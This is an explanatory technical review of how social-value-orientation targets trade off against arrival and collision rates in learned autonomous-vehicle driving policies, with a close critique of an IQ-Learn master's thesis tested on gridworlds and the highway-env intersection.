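# Trade-offs between social alignment and driving competence in learned autonomous vehicle policies

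## Social targets, driving competence and simulated traffic

An automated car at a junction without traffic lights can go first, wait for a gap in the cross traffic, or never cross. If it goes first, its passenger gets through quickly, but another driver may have to brake. Waiting delays the passenger by some seconds. Never crossing delays nobody on the other road, but the car doesn't complete its trip. Making automated cars more considerate of other people may therefore cause them to arrive less often, crash more, or stop driving altogether. Researchers have measured this effect mostly in simulated traffic, and their results range from a steep drop in driving competence to an improvement.

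The cars in these experiments learn a driving policy, a rule that maps what a car observes, such as its own speed and the positions of nearby vehicles, to what it does next. The rule is usually a neural network, and training sets the network's numbers. In reinforcement learning, one such training method, the car drives thousands of simulated trips. The simulator returns a number, called the reward, after each step, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward over the whole trip.

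Small choices in the reward can lead a policy to learn to stand still, even when the reward contains no social term. The Farama Foundation maintains highway-env, a collection of simulated driving tasks, one of which is to cross an unsignalised intersection among other vehicles. The default settings for this task give 1 for arriving, 1 for high speed and −5 for a collision, and end the trip after 13 seconds. The car chooses among target speeds of 0, 4.5 and 9 metres per second. A car that always chooses zero earns no bonus and, unless something runs into it, no penalty. Without the speed bonus, and with the other two terms counted once each, trying to cross has a higher expected reward than standing still only when the chance of a collision is below one in six.

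Learning from demonstrations uses recordings of people driving. The simplest method trains the policy to do what the human driver did in the same situation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward under which the recorded behaviour is close to optimal, then derives a policy from that reward. With demonstrations, the designer does not have to specify everything that good driving involves, but the policy also learns the recorded drivers' mix of courtesy and aggression.

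### What a designer can ask for

*Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, adopts a definition of social interaction that roughly covers any situation in which two road users may be about to occupy the same piece of road at the same time. The law leaves much of what happens next open. For instance, it forbids a collision when a driver changes lanes in a jam but does not describe how drivers should make room for one another. *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025) defines socially compliant driving as predictable behaviour that meets the expectations of surrounding road users in such encounters, including local driving cultures and informal rules. That definition is too broad to train a policy on, so an experimenter has to choose a social target, meaning a specified behaviour that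 a policy can be trained towards and tested for.

The most direct social target adds other road users' delay, braking or risk to the reward, with a weight the designer chooses. Only any weight left on the car's own reward encourages it to make progress.

Similarity to human driving is a different social target. Wang and colleagues argue that it makes a car's behavior easier to understand. When a car rigidly waits three seconds at every stop sign, the people around it cannot tell why it is not moving. Human drivers nearly always reach their destinations, so a policy that matched them would too, and a loss of competence under this target suggests an imperfect match or poor data. The target does not guarantee considerate driving, because people cut in and a policy that copied them faithfully would do the same.

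A passenger may also request a driving style, such as brisk or relaxed. The target is then the passenger's preference, which may not suit people outside the car. Driving aggressively on request would align the policy well with the passenger but poorly with other drivers who have to brake.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists had a measure for the weight that people give to others long before anyone applied it to cars. Social value orientation (SVO) describes how a person divides resources between themselves and someone else. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, present a test with six main questions, each offering a range of possible splits. In one of them the respondent takes any amount between 50 and 100, and the other person gets 150 minus that amount. The scorer averages what the respondent kept and what the respondent gave over the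 six questions, subtracts 50 from each average, and computes

SVO angle = arctan [(average given − 50) / (average kept − 50)].

A consistently self-interested person scores between about −8° and 8°. Someone who maximises the joint total scores between about 37° and 53°, and the most generous answers possible give 61.39°. In a sample of 56 people, an average of about 59% were classed as prosocial and 35% as individualistic across three tests of the same trait. Scores on the new test were stable from one week to the next (a correlation of 0.915), but correlated much more weakly (0.239) with behaviour in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other.

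Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought the angle into driving. They gave each driver a utility of the form

total reward = cos(angle) × own reward + sin(angle) × others' reward.

At an angle of 0°, only the driver's own reward counts (egoistic). At 45° the two rewards count equally (prosocial), at 90° only the other party's counts (altruistic), and at −45° the driver gains from the other's loss (competitive). This scale differs slightly from the one psychologists use, because a designer can set the angle to 90°, which no set of answers to the test by Murphy and colleagues could produce.

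Schwarting and colleagues used the formula mainly to read other drivers. Their car tracks an approaching vehicle, generates the path that vehicle would take under each of several angles, and picks the angle whose path best matches the observed motion. It then solves for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver gains by changing only their own plan, and carries out its part. On 92 highway merges recorded in the United States, the researchers compared the predictions with those of a model that treats other cars as obstacles keeping to their lanes. Modeling the interaction as a game between egoistic drivers cut the error by 5%. Using the best fixed angle for each interaction cut it by 18%, and updating the angle from moment to moment cut it by 25%.

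Schwarting and colleagues also simulated a left turn across a stream of oncoming cars that "might never fully clear". Two egoistic cars drove on, an altruistic one slowed, and the automated car turned in the gap. These results support the angle as a description of human drivers. They do not show how a car's arrivals change when a designer raises its angle. Schwarting and colleagues mention that a user could set the angle, in which case the user would choose how much weight the car gives to others.

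The designer must also decide what others' reward in the formula contains. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Learn2Drive*, use the same cosine and sine but replace the reward of one other driver with a collective term for the surrounding traffic. When they shifted their car's priority from saving energy to improving traffic flow, the vehicles behind it drove at least 38% faster on average and used at least 59% more energy. Whether this change benefited those drivers depends on whether their reward measures travel time or energy use.

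### The junction with numbers

An invented example shows how the formula can select a car that does not drive. The second and third columns give the assumed payoffs for the three choices at the junction, and the remaining columns give the total reward at three angles.

| Choice | Own payoff | Others' payoff | Total at 0° | Total at 45° | Total at 80° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go first | 4 | −2 | 4.00 | 1.41 | −1.28 |
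| Wait for a gap | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.12 | 2.14 |
| Never cross | −2 | 3 | −2.00 | 0.71 | 2.61 |

Going first and waiting score equally when 4 cos(angle) − 2 sin(angle) equals cos(angle) + 2 sin(angle), which happens when the tangent of the angle is 3/4, at about 37°. Waiting and never crossing score equally when the tangent is 3, at about 72°. The best choice is therefore to go first below 37°, to wait between 37° and 72°, and never to cross above 72°. At 80°, a training procedure that works perfectly will produce a car that never crosses, because that policy scores highest under the designer's formula.

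The switching angles depend on the payoffs, so an angle has meaning only together with the rewards it weights. If the car's penalty for never crossing were 10 instead of 2, waiting would remain the best choice up to about 85°. At exactly 90°, the car's own reward has zero weight, so no penalty on the car can make it move. Doubling every number in the others' column, which could be just a change of units, lowers the two switching angles to about 21° and 56°.

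The comparison also depends on whose payoffs the others' column includes. The 3 for never crossing counts only the drivers on the other road. If including the drivers stuck behind the stationary car lowered that figure to 1, waiting would be better for both the car and everyone else at every angle from 0° to 90°. Some of the apparent conflict between altruism and driving may therefore come from a reward that leaves out part of the traffic.

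### Measuring whether the car can drive

Experimenters usually test a policy on many short trips, or episodes. An episode ends in an arrival if the car reaches its destination, a collision if it hits something or is hit, or a timeout if it runs out of time. The rates of these three outcomes add up to 100% if the simulator has no other way of ending an episode. Average speed and time spent stopped add detail but are hard to interpret alone. For example, a car that waits ten seconds at a stop line may be yielding to others or unable to proceed, and only the arrival rate can be used to distinguish the two.

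Roboticists call this paralysis the "freezing robot problem." In *Human-centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO*, Crosato, Wei and colleagues attribute it to motion planners that overestimate collision risk, and they add a social term to the reward as a remedy. They intend SVO to get the car moving, the opposite of its effect above 72° in the invented junction.

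Collision rates are misleading when policies differ in how often they enter the junction. In a hypothetical example, two policies each run for 1,000 episodes, and every car that enters either arrives or crashes.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the car enters the junction | 950 | 200 |
| Collisions | 38 | 16 |
| Arrivals | 912 | 184 |
| Timeouts | 50 | 800 |
| Collisions per episode | 3.8% | 1.6% |
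| Collisions per entry | 4% | 8% |

Policy B is twice as likely to crash each time it enters the junction, even though it has less than half as many collisions per episode. It has few collisions because it rarely enters, and a policy that never moved could have a collision rate close to zero. Counting only resolved episodes, those that end in an arrival or a collision, corrects the collision figure but leaves out the timeouts. Policy B arrives in 92% of its resolved episodes but only 18% of all episodes, so readers need to see the timeouts alongside either figure.

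Some benchmarks build this check into the score. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for driving planners, reports a success rate that counts a run as failed if the car has a severe collision, leaves the road, drives the wrong way or makes extremely little progress. A car parked at the junction fails for lack of progress. The benchmark also reports how often a planner scores above 0.5 on every core measure, including safety and efficiency, so a very good safety score cannot make up for a very poor efficiency score.

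### The traffic around the car

All these measures depend on what the other vehicles do. In an open-loop test, the policy predicts a path and the experimenter compares it with the path a human took. The prediction does not affect what happens next, so the test cannot show the consequences of a mistake. In closed-loop simulation, the policy controls the car under test (the ego vehicle), and each action affects the situation the car faces in the next step. The other vehicles may still not respond to the ego vehicle. Three kinds of surrounding traffic are common, and a considerate car fares differently in each.

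Rule-based reactive cars mostly follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, designed to reproduce motorway jams. Each car sets its acceleration by

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²],

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the gap the driver wants. The wanted gap grows with speed and with how fast the car is closing in. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up towards v₀. When the gap shrinks the term grows and the car brakes, early enough that it does not hit the vehicle in front.

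IDM covers a single lane and a single leader. It does not represent crossing traffic or courtesy, so a simulator that uses it at a junction has to add its own rules. Peng and colleagues find that IDM cars behave uncooperatively at junctions and react late to vehicles that are not directly ahead. On a set of hard scenarios, an ego vehicle driven by the same planner had a collision rate of 2.33% among IDM cars and 1.45% among cars controlled by a model trained on human driving. The lack of cooperation may matter a good deal for a social target. The left turn that Schwarting and colleagues simulated worked because one oncoming driver made room. If no simulated driver ever does, a car that waits to be let in will wait until the timeout, and the experiment may overstate how much patience would delay the same car among people.

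Replayed traffic consists of real vehicles' recorded paths. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) notes in its description of the nuPlan benchmark that the recorded vehicles follow these paths strictly and do not react to the ego vehicle. They do not brake if it pulls out or benefit if it gives way. Because the ego vehicle cannot change their outcomes except by colliding with them, replay is poorly suited to testing how much weight a policy gives to other drivers' outcomes. Replay can still show whether a policy drives as the recorded person did.

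Whether the simulated traffic is replayed or reactive can change which planner scores higher. *MDG* (2025) lists scores on one nuPlan test set, each combining progress, at-fault collisions and staying on the road. PlanTF, a learned planner, scores 84.27 in replayed traffic and 76.95 in reactive traffic. The IDM rule, this time driving the ego vehicle, scores 75.60 and 77.33. PlanTF therefore leads by almost nine points in replayed traffic but trails slightly in reactive traffic. Neither planner has a social target, so a difference of several points between two experiments on social steering could come from the traffic alone.

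In self-play, copies of the policy also drive the other vehicles, so the traffic reacts to the ego vehicle and improves along with it. However, adjusting the policy then changes how every vehicle behaves. At 50° in the invented junction, every copy would choose to wait, and if each waits for the others, nobody crosses. A single such car among ordinary drivers would get through at the next gap.

### Sweeps, frontiers and two sources of loss

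To measure how much a social target reduces driving competence, experimenters run a parameter sweep, in which they vary one setting and keep everything else fixed. If the setting is the target angle, they might train a policy at every 15° from 0° to 90° and test each policy in the same traffic. Because training involves chance, careful experimenters repeat each setting several times with different random starting points.

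Each tested policy gives a point on a chart, with social alignment on one axis and competence on the other. Suppose one policy arrives in 90% of episodes and delays other drivers by 4 seconds on average, while another arrives in 80% and delays them by 5. The second is worse on both counts, so nobody has a reason to choose it. A third that arrives in 80% and delays others by 2 seconds is a real alternative to the first. The trade-off frontier consists of the policies that no other policy beats on both counts. Results off the frontier provide little evidence that the two goals must conflict, since a better policy has already shown that the loss was avoidable. Alignment must also be measured, because the behaviour that training produces may not match what the designer intended when setting the angle.

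A drop in competence along a sweep can have two sources. One is the social target itself, since even a policy trained directly on the weighted reward may drive less well than one trained without the social term. The other is steering, which may produce a policy that drives less well than the directly trained one. For example, if an unsteered policy reaches its destination in 95% of episodes, a directly trained one in 85% and the steered one in 60%, the target accounts for 10 percentage points of the drop and steering for the other 25.

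The invented junction cleanly separates the effect of the social target from the effect of imperfect training. At 80°, a car that never crosses is doing what its target rewards, so better training would not help and the designer has to change the angle or the payoffs. At 45°, the best choice is to wait for a gap and then go, so a car that never crosses has failed to learn it. More data or a better training method might fix this without changing the target. In a real experiment, this separation is only as reliable as the directly trained policy used for comparison. If that policy is poorly trained, some of the loss caused by training will be wrongly attributed to the social target.

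## A policy steered by a social angle: the IQ-Learn method and its gridworld tests

Recordings of ordinary traffic include drivers who stop at a junction and drivers who accelerate through it, so the recordings alone do not determine how a policy trained on them will cross. In *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis defended at Delft University of Technology on 28 May 2026, Koev (2026) proposed that the designer should choose the behaviour by setting a target angle during training. The experiments test whether a single mixed set of demonstrations can produce an egoistic, a prosocial or an altruistic policy when only the angle changes. The demonstrations come in equal parts from artificial drivers optimised for 0°, 45° and 90°, because recordings of real people are not labelled with the driver's intentions.

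### Why the demonstrations leave the reward open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, but many rewards fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, including the demonstrated one, and doubling every number in a reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore calls the problem ill-posed. More recordings from the same junction would not fully solve it. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations from one fixed environment narrow the reward only to a family specific to that environment, but demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can remove the ambiguity.

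That remedy assumes an expert with one reward. When drivers want different things, a method must also decide whose reward to infer. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) first groups trajectories with similar motion, without knowing in advance how many kinds of driver there are, and then learns a separate reward for each group. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps all the demonstrators together and requires a stated figure for how far each one falls short of optimal. It uses these figures to rule out rewards and keeps only those compatible with every demonstrator.

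Koev objects that grouping the recordings produces several rewards without a way to choose which one the car should use. Koev also objects to treating some drivers as worse than others, because a cautious driver and an assertive one may both be driving well by their own standards. The thesis therefore keeps all the recordings together and uses the target angle to choose among the rewards that fit them.

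### How IQ-Learn gets a reward from one function

Many inverse methods repeat a slow loop in which they guess a reward, train a policy on it, compare that policy with the demonstrations and guess again. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the loop by learning a single function, Q(s, a). It estimates the total future reward of taking action a in situation s and choosing well afterwards. The version they use is "soft", meaning that the policy chooses at random but favours actions with higher Q-values:

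probability of a in s = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, ·),

where the sum runs over all the actions available. The value of being in a situation, called the soft value, then follows from the same numbers:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, ·).

If Q covers everything from now on and V covers everything from the next situation s′ on, the difference between them is the reward for the present step:

r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

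The discount γ, which Koev sets at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. At the end of a trip there is no next situation, so r equals Q. Koev calls r the implicit reward because no separate network represents it.

Suppose a car at the junction has Q-values of 2 for stopping, 1 for driving slowly and 0 for driving fast. The policy stops 67% of the time, drives slowly 24% and drives fast 9%, and the soft value is 2.41. If stopping leads to a situation with a value of 1.5, the implicit reward for stopping is 2 − 0.99 × 1.5, or about 0.52.

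Training adjusts Q to make a loss as small as possible. With the settings in the thesis, and in the form that Garg and colleagues give for them, the loss is

L = −E[r] + E[V(s) − γV(s′)] + 0.5 E[r²].

E stands for an average. The averages of r and r² are taken over the demonstrations, but the middle average can also include situations the learner reached by its own driving.

The demonstration term, −E[r], falls as the implicit reward of demonstrated actions rises. Raising Q-values could lower this term without limit, so the value term, E[V(s) − γV(s′)], offsets it. Because V(s) depends on all the actions available in a situation, training can lower the sum of the two terms only by raising the Q-value of the demonstrated action relative to its alternatives. This is clearest when both averages are taken over demonstrations, because the terms then add up to the average of V(s) − Q(s, a), the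 negative log-probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrated action. The size penalty, 0.5 E[r²], keeps the implicit reward from growing without limit.

Garg and colleagues showed that this works well with a single expert. On a simulated humanoid robot, a policy trained on one demonstration scored 5,227, against 5,313 for the expert and 233 for an older method that trains a policy and a judge against each other. With a mixed set of drivers, however, no term in the loss favours one kind of driver over another, so the policy can learn whatever behaviour fits the pool as a whole. In both gridworlds, that behaviour was stopping.

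### Two rewards for every recorded step

Koev labels each step of each demonstration with an own reward and a social reward. The own reward gives credit for progress along the route and for speed, as long as the car stays on the road, and subtracts a small amount at each step. Arriving earns a bonus, and a collision or timeout brings a penalty.

The social reward applies only in an influence zone, an area around the point where the two roads cross. Outside the zone, or when no traffic is nearby, it is zero. Inside the zone it is

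social reward = y × (1 − speed / top speed) × n − d × Σ min(max(Δv, 1) / 5, 1).

The first part rewards the car for yielding. It grows as the car slows down and as the number of nearby vehicles, n, increases. The second part penalises the car for making others brake, where Δv is the speed in metres per second that a neighbour has lost since the previous step. The designer sets the weights y and d, which are positive. Koev intends losses below 1 metre per second to add no penalty, but the printed formula replaces every such loss with 1, so a neighbour that has not slowed still adds a fifth of the full penalty.

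A car can collect this reward passively by parking inside the influence zone, where it receives the yielding credit at every step for as long as other vehicles keep approaching. Koev's claim that the reward requires active interaction does hold for a car that stays away from the junction.

Koev arrived at this signal after trying the definition that driving research took from psychology, in which the social reward is whatever the other drivers receive. In the thesis's final test, a simulated intersection, this classical version barely distinguished prosocial from altruistic experts. Other drivers received average totals of 12.16 and 12.24 over a trip, respectively. Once the car is out of the other drivers' way, further restraint makes little difference to them.

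Koev measures how far apart the expert groups are with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. In the thesis, values between −0.2 and 0.2 count as negligible, and values below −0.8 or above 0.8 count as large.

| Experts compared | Own reward | Social reward, classical | Social reward, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic and prosocial | 0.67 | −1.17 | −0.46 |
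| Prosocial and altruistic | 1.93 | −0.02 | −0.17 |
| Egoistic and altruistic | 2.96 | −1.16 | −0.72 |

With the new signal, the difference between the prosocial and altruistic experts goes from −0.02 to −0.17, which is still negligible by the thesis's own standard. If total social rewards followed bell curves, a random altruistic trip would have a higher total than a random prosocial one about 55% of the time. The new signal also separates the egoistic experts from the other two groups less well than the classical signal did.

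Koev defends the change by arguing that all three values for the new signal are negative, so the more social group always scores higher and many small adjustments in training add up in one direction. But the three classical values are negative too. Prosocial and altruistic experts differ most clearly in their own reward, at 1.93, so a method steering with these labels can tell the two groups apart mostly by how much progress they give up.

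### Adding the target to the loss

To steer the policy, Koev combines the two labels with the cosine and sine formula into a single number, R_total, for the chosen target angle. The labels enter as discounted totals over the trip, not as rewards for single steps. Training then minimises the IQ-Learn loss plus

E[(r − λ·R_total)²],

averaged over the demonstrations. The added loss is smallest when the implicit reward equals λ times R_total, so training has to find Q-values that both fit the recorded driving and come close to the social target.

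Koev describes λ as the strength of the steering, but in the printed formula it multiplies the target and not the penalty. Setting λ = 0 therefore does not give back standard IQ-Learn, although Koev writes that it does. The added loss becomes E[r²], which pulls every implicit reward towards zero. The original loss already contains this term with a weight of 0.5, so its total weight is 1.5, three times that in standard IQ-Learn.

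Multiplying out the square shows what λ does control:

(r − λ·R_total)² = r² − 2λ·R_total·r + λ²·R_total².

The last piece does not depend on Q and has no effect on training. The r² piece is the same at every λ. Only the middle piece carries the social target, and adding it to the demonstration term gives

−E[(1 + 2λ·R_total) r].

Steering therefore amounts to giving each demonstrated step a weight of 1 + 2λ·R_total. With a target of 0°, R_total is just the own total. At λ = 0.1, a step with a total of 2 gets a weight of 1.4, and a step with a total of −5 gets a weight of 0. At λ = 1, the weights are 5 and −9, and the negative weight makes training lower the implicit reward of what the driver did.

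The thesis rejects the alternative of leaving the loss unchanged and showing the learner more of the demonstrations that match the target. Koev argues that such reweighting discards useful driving, such as a skilled manoeuvre by an egoistic driver, and gives the network no direct signal about the reward. The chosen loss is closer to reweighting than Koev suggests, because although it keeps every step at full weight in the value term and the size penalty, it can give a step negative weight in the demonstration term.

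Koev also considered subtracting λ·R_total from the implicit reward inside the demonstration term, a change the thesis calls a Bellman target shift. The demonstration term and the size penalty would then apply to two different quantities. The designer would also have to match λ to the scale of the Q-values, which nobody knows before training.

A close precedent, *SPRINQL* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024), puts the strength parameter on the penalty itself. It combines demonstrations of several skill levels and adds a penalty of the form weight × (r − reference reward)², where the reference is higher for more skilled demonstrators. Setting the weight to zero removes the penalty. *SPRINQL* also proves that adding the square removes some of IQ-Learn's mathematical guarantees. The problem may no longer have a unique solution, and the simple formula for the policy may no longer give the best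 policy for a given Q. Hoang and colleagues restore these properties by replacing their objective with a more tractable approximation. Koev adds the square directly, so the case for that method depends on its experimental results.

### A junction of 25 cells

The smallest test uses a five-by-five grid. The ego vehicle drives east, one other car drives north, and each starts two cells from the middle cell, where their paths meet. At every step the ego vehicle either waits or moves forward one cell. The other car moves forward unless that would put both cars in the middle cell, in which case it waits a step. The ego vehicle gets 10 for its own arrival and loses 1 per step, and the social reward is the same for the other car's arrival. This social reward in effect follows the classical definition, since it counts what the other driver receives.

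Koev trained one policy without steering and three with it, all on the same mixed demonstrations.

| Target | What the car does |
|---|---|
| No steering | Waits four times, then drives |
| 0° | Drives at once, and the other car holds back |
| 45° | Waits once, then drives |
| 90° | Waits four times, then drives |

The angle clearly changes behaviour at 0° and 45°. One wait is enough to let the other car through, because that car then reaches the middle a step earlier and moves on. The three extra waits at 90° delay the ego vehicle without helping anyone, but the target does not penalise them because the ego vehicle's time has zero weight at that angle. The unsteered policy already waits four times, so it is unclear from the 90° result whether steering had any effect.

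### A larger grid with random traffic

The second grid has seven by seven cells and up to two other cars, one of which appears at random. The ego vehicle has seven possible positions and three speeds (stopped, one cell or two cells). Each other car has eight possible positions, including "not there yet", and three speeds. This gives 7 × 3 × (8 × 3)² = 12,096 possible situations, few enough to calculate the best action in each. Koev did this calculation for a version of the grid without random traffic but recorded the experts in the version with it, so the experts are not exactly optimal for the traffic they meet.

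The ego vehicle receives up to 0.4 per step for speed and 2 for arriving, and loses 0.3 per step and 5 for a collision. It receives 0.2 in social reward for each approaching vehicle when it slows or stops near the crossing, and loses at least 1 when it forces another car to slow down. The other cars have priority, but they brake if the ego vehicle is about to hit them. The trip times out after 25 steps.

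To check the steering, Koev computes a realised angle from the average social and own rewards that the finished policy collects.

| Target | Realised angle | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 152° | Stops before the crossing and never crosses |
| 0° | −42° | Crosses at full speed whatever the traffic |
| 45° | 39° | Stops for a car one cell away, sometimes crosses when traffic is three or more cells away |
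| 90° | 152° | Stops before the crossing and never crosses |

The policy trained for 45° is the best evidence for the method. It learned to yield selectively from demonstrations in which a third of the drivers push through and another third put no weight on their own progress. Its realised angle is within 6° of the target, while the other two steered policies miss theirs by 42° and 62°. A realised angle above 90° means the car collected social reward while its own total reward was negative, which happens when it waits at the crossing until time runs out.

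The unsteered policy and the one trained for 90° behave identically, but probably for different reasons. At 90° the rewards favour standing still. Each step of waiting with one vehicle approaching adds 0.2 to the social reward and subtracts 0.3 from the own reward, so the weighted sum is positive at any angle above about 56°, or above about 37° with two vehicles approaching. At 90° the own reward has zero weight, as in the invented junction, so the bonus for arriving, which is part of it, has no effect.

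That explanation does not apply to the unsteered policy, because two of the three groups of experts were optimised for targets that give weight to arriving. Koev suggests that stopping fits the frequent yielding in the prosocial and altruistic demonstrations without committing the policy to the egoistic ones. If so, the failure comes from training on a mix of demonstrations, and a designer might be able to fix it without making the policy less considerate of others.

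### How much steering it takes

Koev tested this on the same grid by training policies for the egoistic target at 13 values of λ between 0 and 5. The steering had no visible effect up to λ = 0.5, and the realised angle stayed near 152°. The policies began to change at about 0.7, slowly and with large differences between training runs. They reliably adopted the egoistic behaviour from 1.0, and raising λ beyond 1.5 no longer sped up the change. The runs at λ = 0 stayed close to the unsteered policy's angle, so the extra penalty on r² does not seem to have mattered much here.

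Across this transition, the car's average own total rose from about −5 to about 2, its social total fell from about 3 to about −2, and its success rate rose from below 40% to nearly 100%. The lower success rate is hard to reconcile with the description of an unsteered car that never crosses, because such a car should have a success rate of zero.

The totals explain the realised angle of −42°. A car that gains 2 while others lose 2 has an angle of −45°. To reach 0°, it would have to drive egoistically without making anyone brake. The thesis's appendix calls −42° the target angle, although Koev had set the target at 0°. The appendix counts a run as aligned if its angle is within 20° of the target, so a policy at −42° would fail against the original target. The sweep therefore shows that the policies settle on a stable behaviour, but not that they reach the angle the designer asked for.

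Steering clearly restored driving competence in this experiment, but only at 0°, the one target with no social term. The steering signal there is the car's own reward, which includes credit for speed and a bonus for arriving, so the sweep mainly shows that a policy impaired by mixed demonstrations drives better once it is rewarded for arriving. Koev reports no success rates for the prosocial target on this grid and no sweep of λ at 45°. The egoistic policy's success also depends on the simulated traffic, because its car crosses at full speed regardless of other cars and gets through because they brake.

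## The same method at a simulated intersection: what was lost and how it was measured

In the larger gridworld, Koev measured how steering affects driving competence only at 0°, the one target without a social term. The last test in the thesis applies the same training loss to an intersection with continuous motion. It covers all three target angles, and Koev reports arrivals, collisions and timeouts for both the steered policies and the experts that supplied the demonstrations.

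### The junction and its drivers

The test uses intersection-v1, a four-way junction without traffic lights in the highway-env simulator. The simulator keeps the ego vehicle in its lane, so the policy only chooses a target speed of 0, 4.5 or 9 metres per second. It chooses once per second, and an episode lasts at most 20 seconds.

The policy observes up to ten vehicles, including its own. Seven numbers describe each vehicle's presence, position, velocity and heading. These 70 numbers have too many possible combinations for a table of best actions like the one in the gridworld, so a neural network with two layers of 256 units estimates the Q-values.

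The cross traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model, and each car has a random desired speed, following distance, acceleration and braking. An episode starts with five vehicles, and at each step another appears with a probability of 0.3. Under the Farama Foundation's default settings, an episode starts with ten vehicles, the probability is 0.6, and the episode ends after 13 seconds. Koev's car therefore meets lighter traffic and has more time.

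The vehicle's own reward gives credit for progress and speed and subtracts 0.15 per step. It also adds 1 for arriving and subtracts 2 for a collision or 0.5 for a timeout. The social reward works as in the gridworld. It applies from eight metres along the approach lane and on the lanes through the junction, and it counts only cross traffic within 20 metres.

Koev trained a separate expert for each target angle with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method in which a neural network learns Q-values by trial and error. Each expert trained for five million steps, and its reward was the weighted sum of own and social reward. Koev then mixed the experts' recordings and used them as demonstrations for one unsteered policy and three steered ones. Koev does not state the steering strength, λ, used for the steered policies.

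The results are averages and standard deviations over five random seeds, which Koev describes as evaluation seeds that account for randomness in the traffic. The standard deviations may therefore leave out differences between training runs, which were large in the gridworld at some values of λ.

| Policy | Collisions (%) | Arrivals (%) | Timeouts (%) | Speed (km/h) | Time stopped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
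| Expert, 0° | 29 ± 5.4 | 70 ± 5.3 | 1 ± 0.4 | 28 | 2 |
| Steered, 0° | 29 ± 4.0 | 55 ± 3.3 | 16 ± 2.3 | 20 | 21 |
| Expert, 45° | 25 ± 1.5 | 54 ± 2.7 | 21 ± 3.9 | 16 | 33 |
| Steered, 45° | 23 ± 2.5 | 46 ± 1.7 | 32 ± 1.7 | 16 | 33 |
| Expert, 90° | 29 ± 3.1 | 0 ± 0.0 | 71 ± 3.1 | 5.8 | 62 |
| Steered, 90° | 11 ± 1.7 | 1 ± 1.2 | 88 ± 1.9 | 3.8 | 71 |
| Unsteered | 18.0 ± 2.6 | 23.6 ± 1.4 | 58.4 ± 2.0 | 10.2 | 51.5 |

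Koev concludes from the steered policies that social alignment and driving competence trade off monotonically. As the target angle rises, collisions fall from 29% to 23% to 11%, and arrivals fall from 55% to 46% to 1%. Koev considers the prosocial setting the most useful in practice because it reduces collisions noticeably and keeps arrivals at a reasonable level. The experts' arrivals also fall steadily with the angle, but their collision rates are 29% for the egoistic expert, 25% for the prosocial one and 29% for the altruistic one.

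### Safer crossings or fewer crossings

Part of the fall in collisions may come from crossing less often. Counting only resolved episodes, those that end in an arrival or a collision, removes some of that effect. The following shares are calculated from Koev's rounded figures and do not appear in the thesis.

| Policy | Resolved episodes (% of all) | Collisions (% of resolved) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, 0° | 99 | 29 |
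| Steered, 0° | 84 | 35 |
| Expert, 45° | 79 | 32 |
| Steered, 45° | 69 | 33 |
| Expert, 90° | 29 | 100 |
| Steered, 90° | 12 | 92 |
| Unsteered | 42 | 43 |

In resolved episodes, those that end before the time limit, the steered egoistic and prosocial policies are almost equally dangerous, crashing 35% and 33% of the time. If the prosocial policy had crashed in 35% of its resolved episodes, its overall collision rate would have been about 24% instead of 23%. Its collision rate is six points lower than the egoistic policy's, and about five of those points therefore reflect fewer resolved episodes. The altruistic policy has the lowest collision rate of all seven, but nearly all of its resolved episodes end in a crash.

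This matters for the choice that Koev describes, in which a regulator accepts an arrival rate nine points lower for a collision rate six points lower. Passengers whose trips time out would presumably try again. At the measured rates, 100 completed crossings would take about 182 attempts with 53 collisions under the egoistic policy, and about 217 attempts with 50 collisions under the prosocial one. The prosocial policy therefore has a fifth fewer collisions per attempt but only a twentieth fewer per completed crossing.

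Counting only resolved episodes may understate how often the car tried to cross, because in a timeout it may have entered the junction and stopped there, or still been crossing when the time ran out. Koev does not report how often the car entered. If every collision happened inside the junction, the prosocial policy entered it in between 69% and 100% of episodes, so its collision rate per entry is between 23% and 33%. For the egoistic policy, the range is 29% to 35%. Because the ranges overlap, the prosocial policy may cross more safely than the egoistic one, equally safely or somewhat less safely.

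Some of the prosocial policy's timeouts may also have little to do with the policy itself, because other vehicles can block the road. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) used the same simulator's intersection and found that other vehicles can get stuck and crash into one another, and that even an expert driver could not complete every trip. In Koev's lighter traffic, the egoistic expert timed out in only 1% of episodes, so the road is seldom blocked for a car that goes at once, but blockages have more time to form in front of a car that waits.

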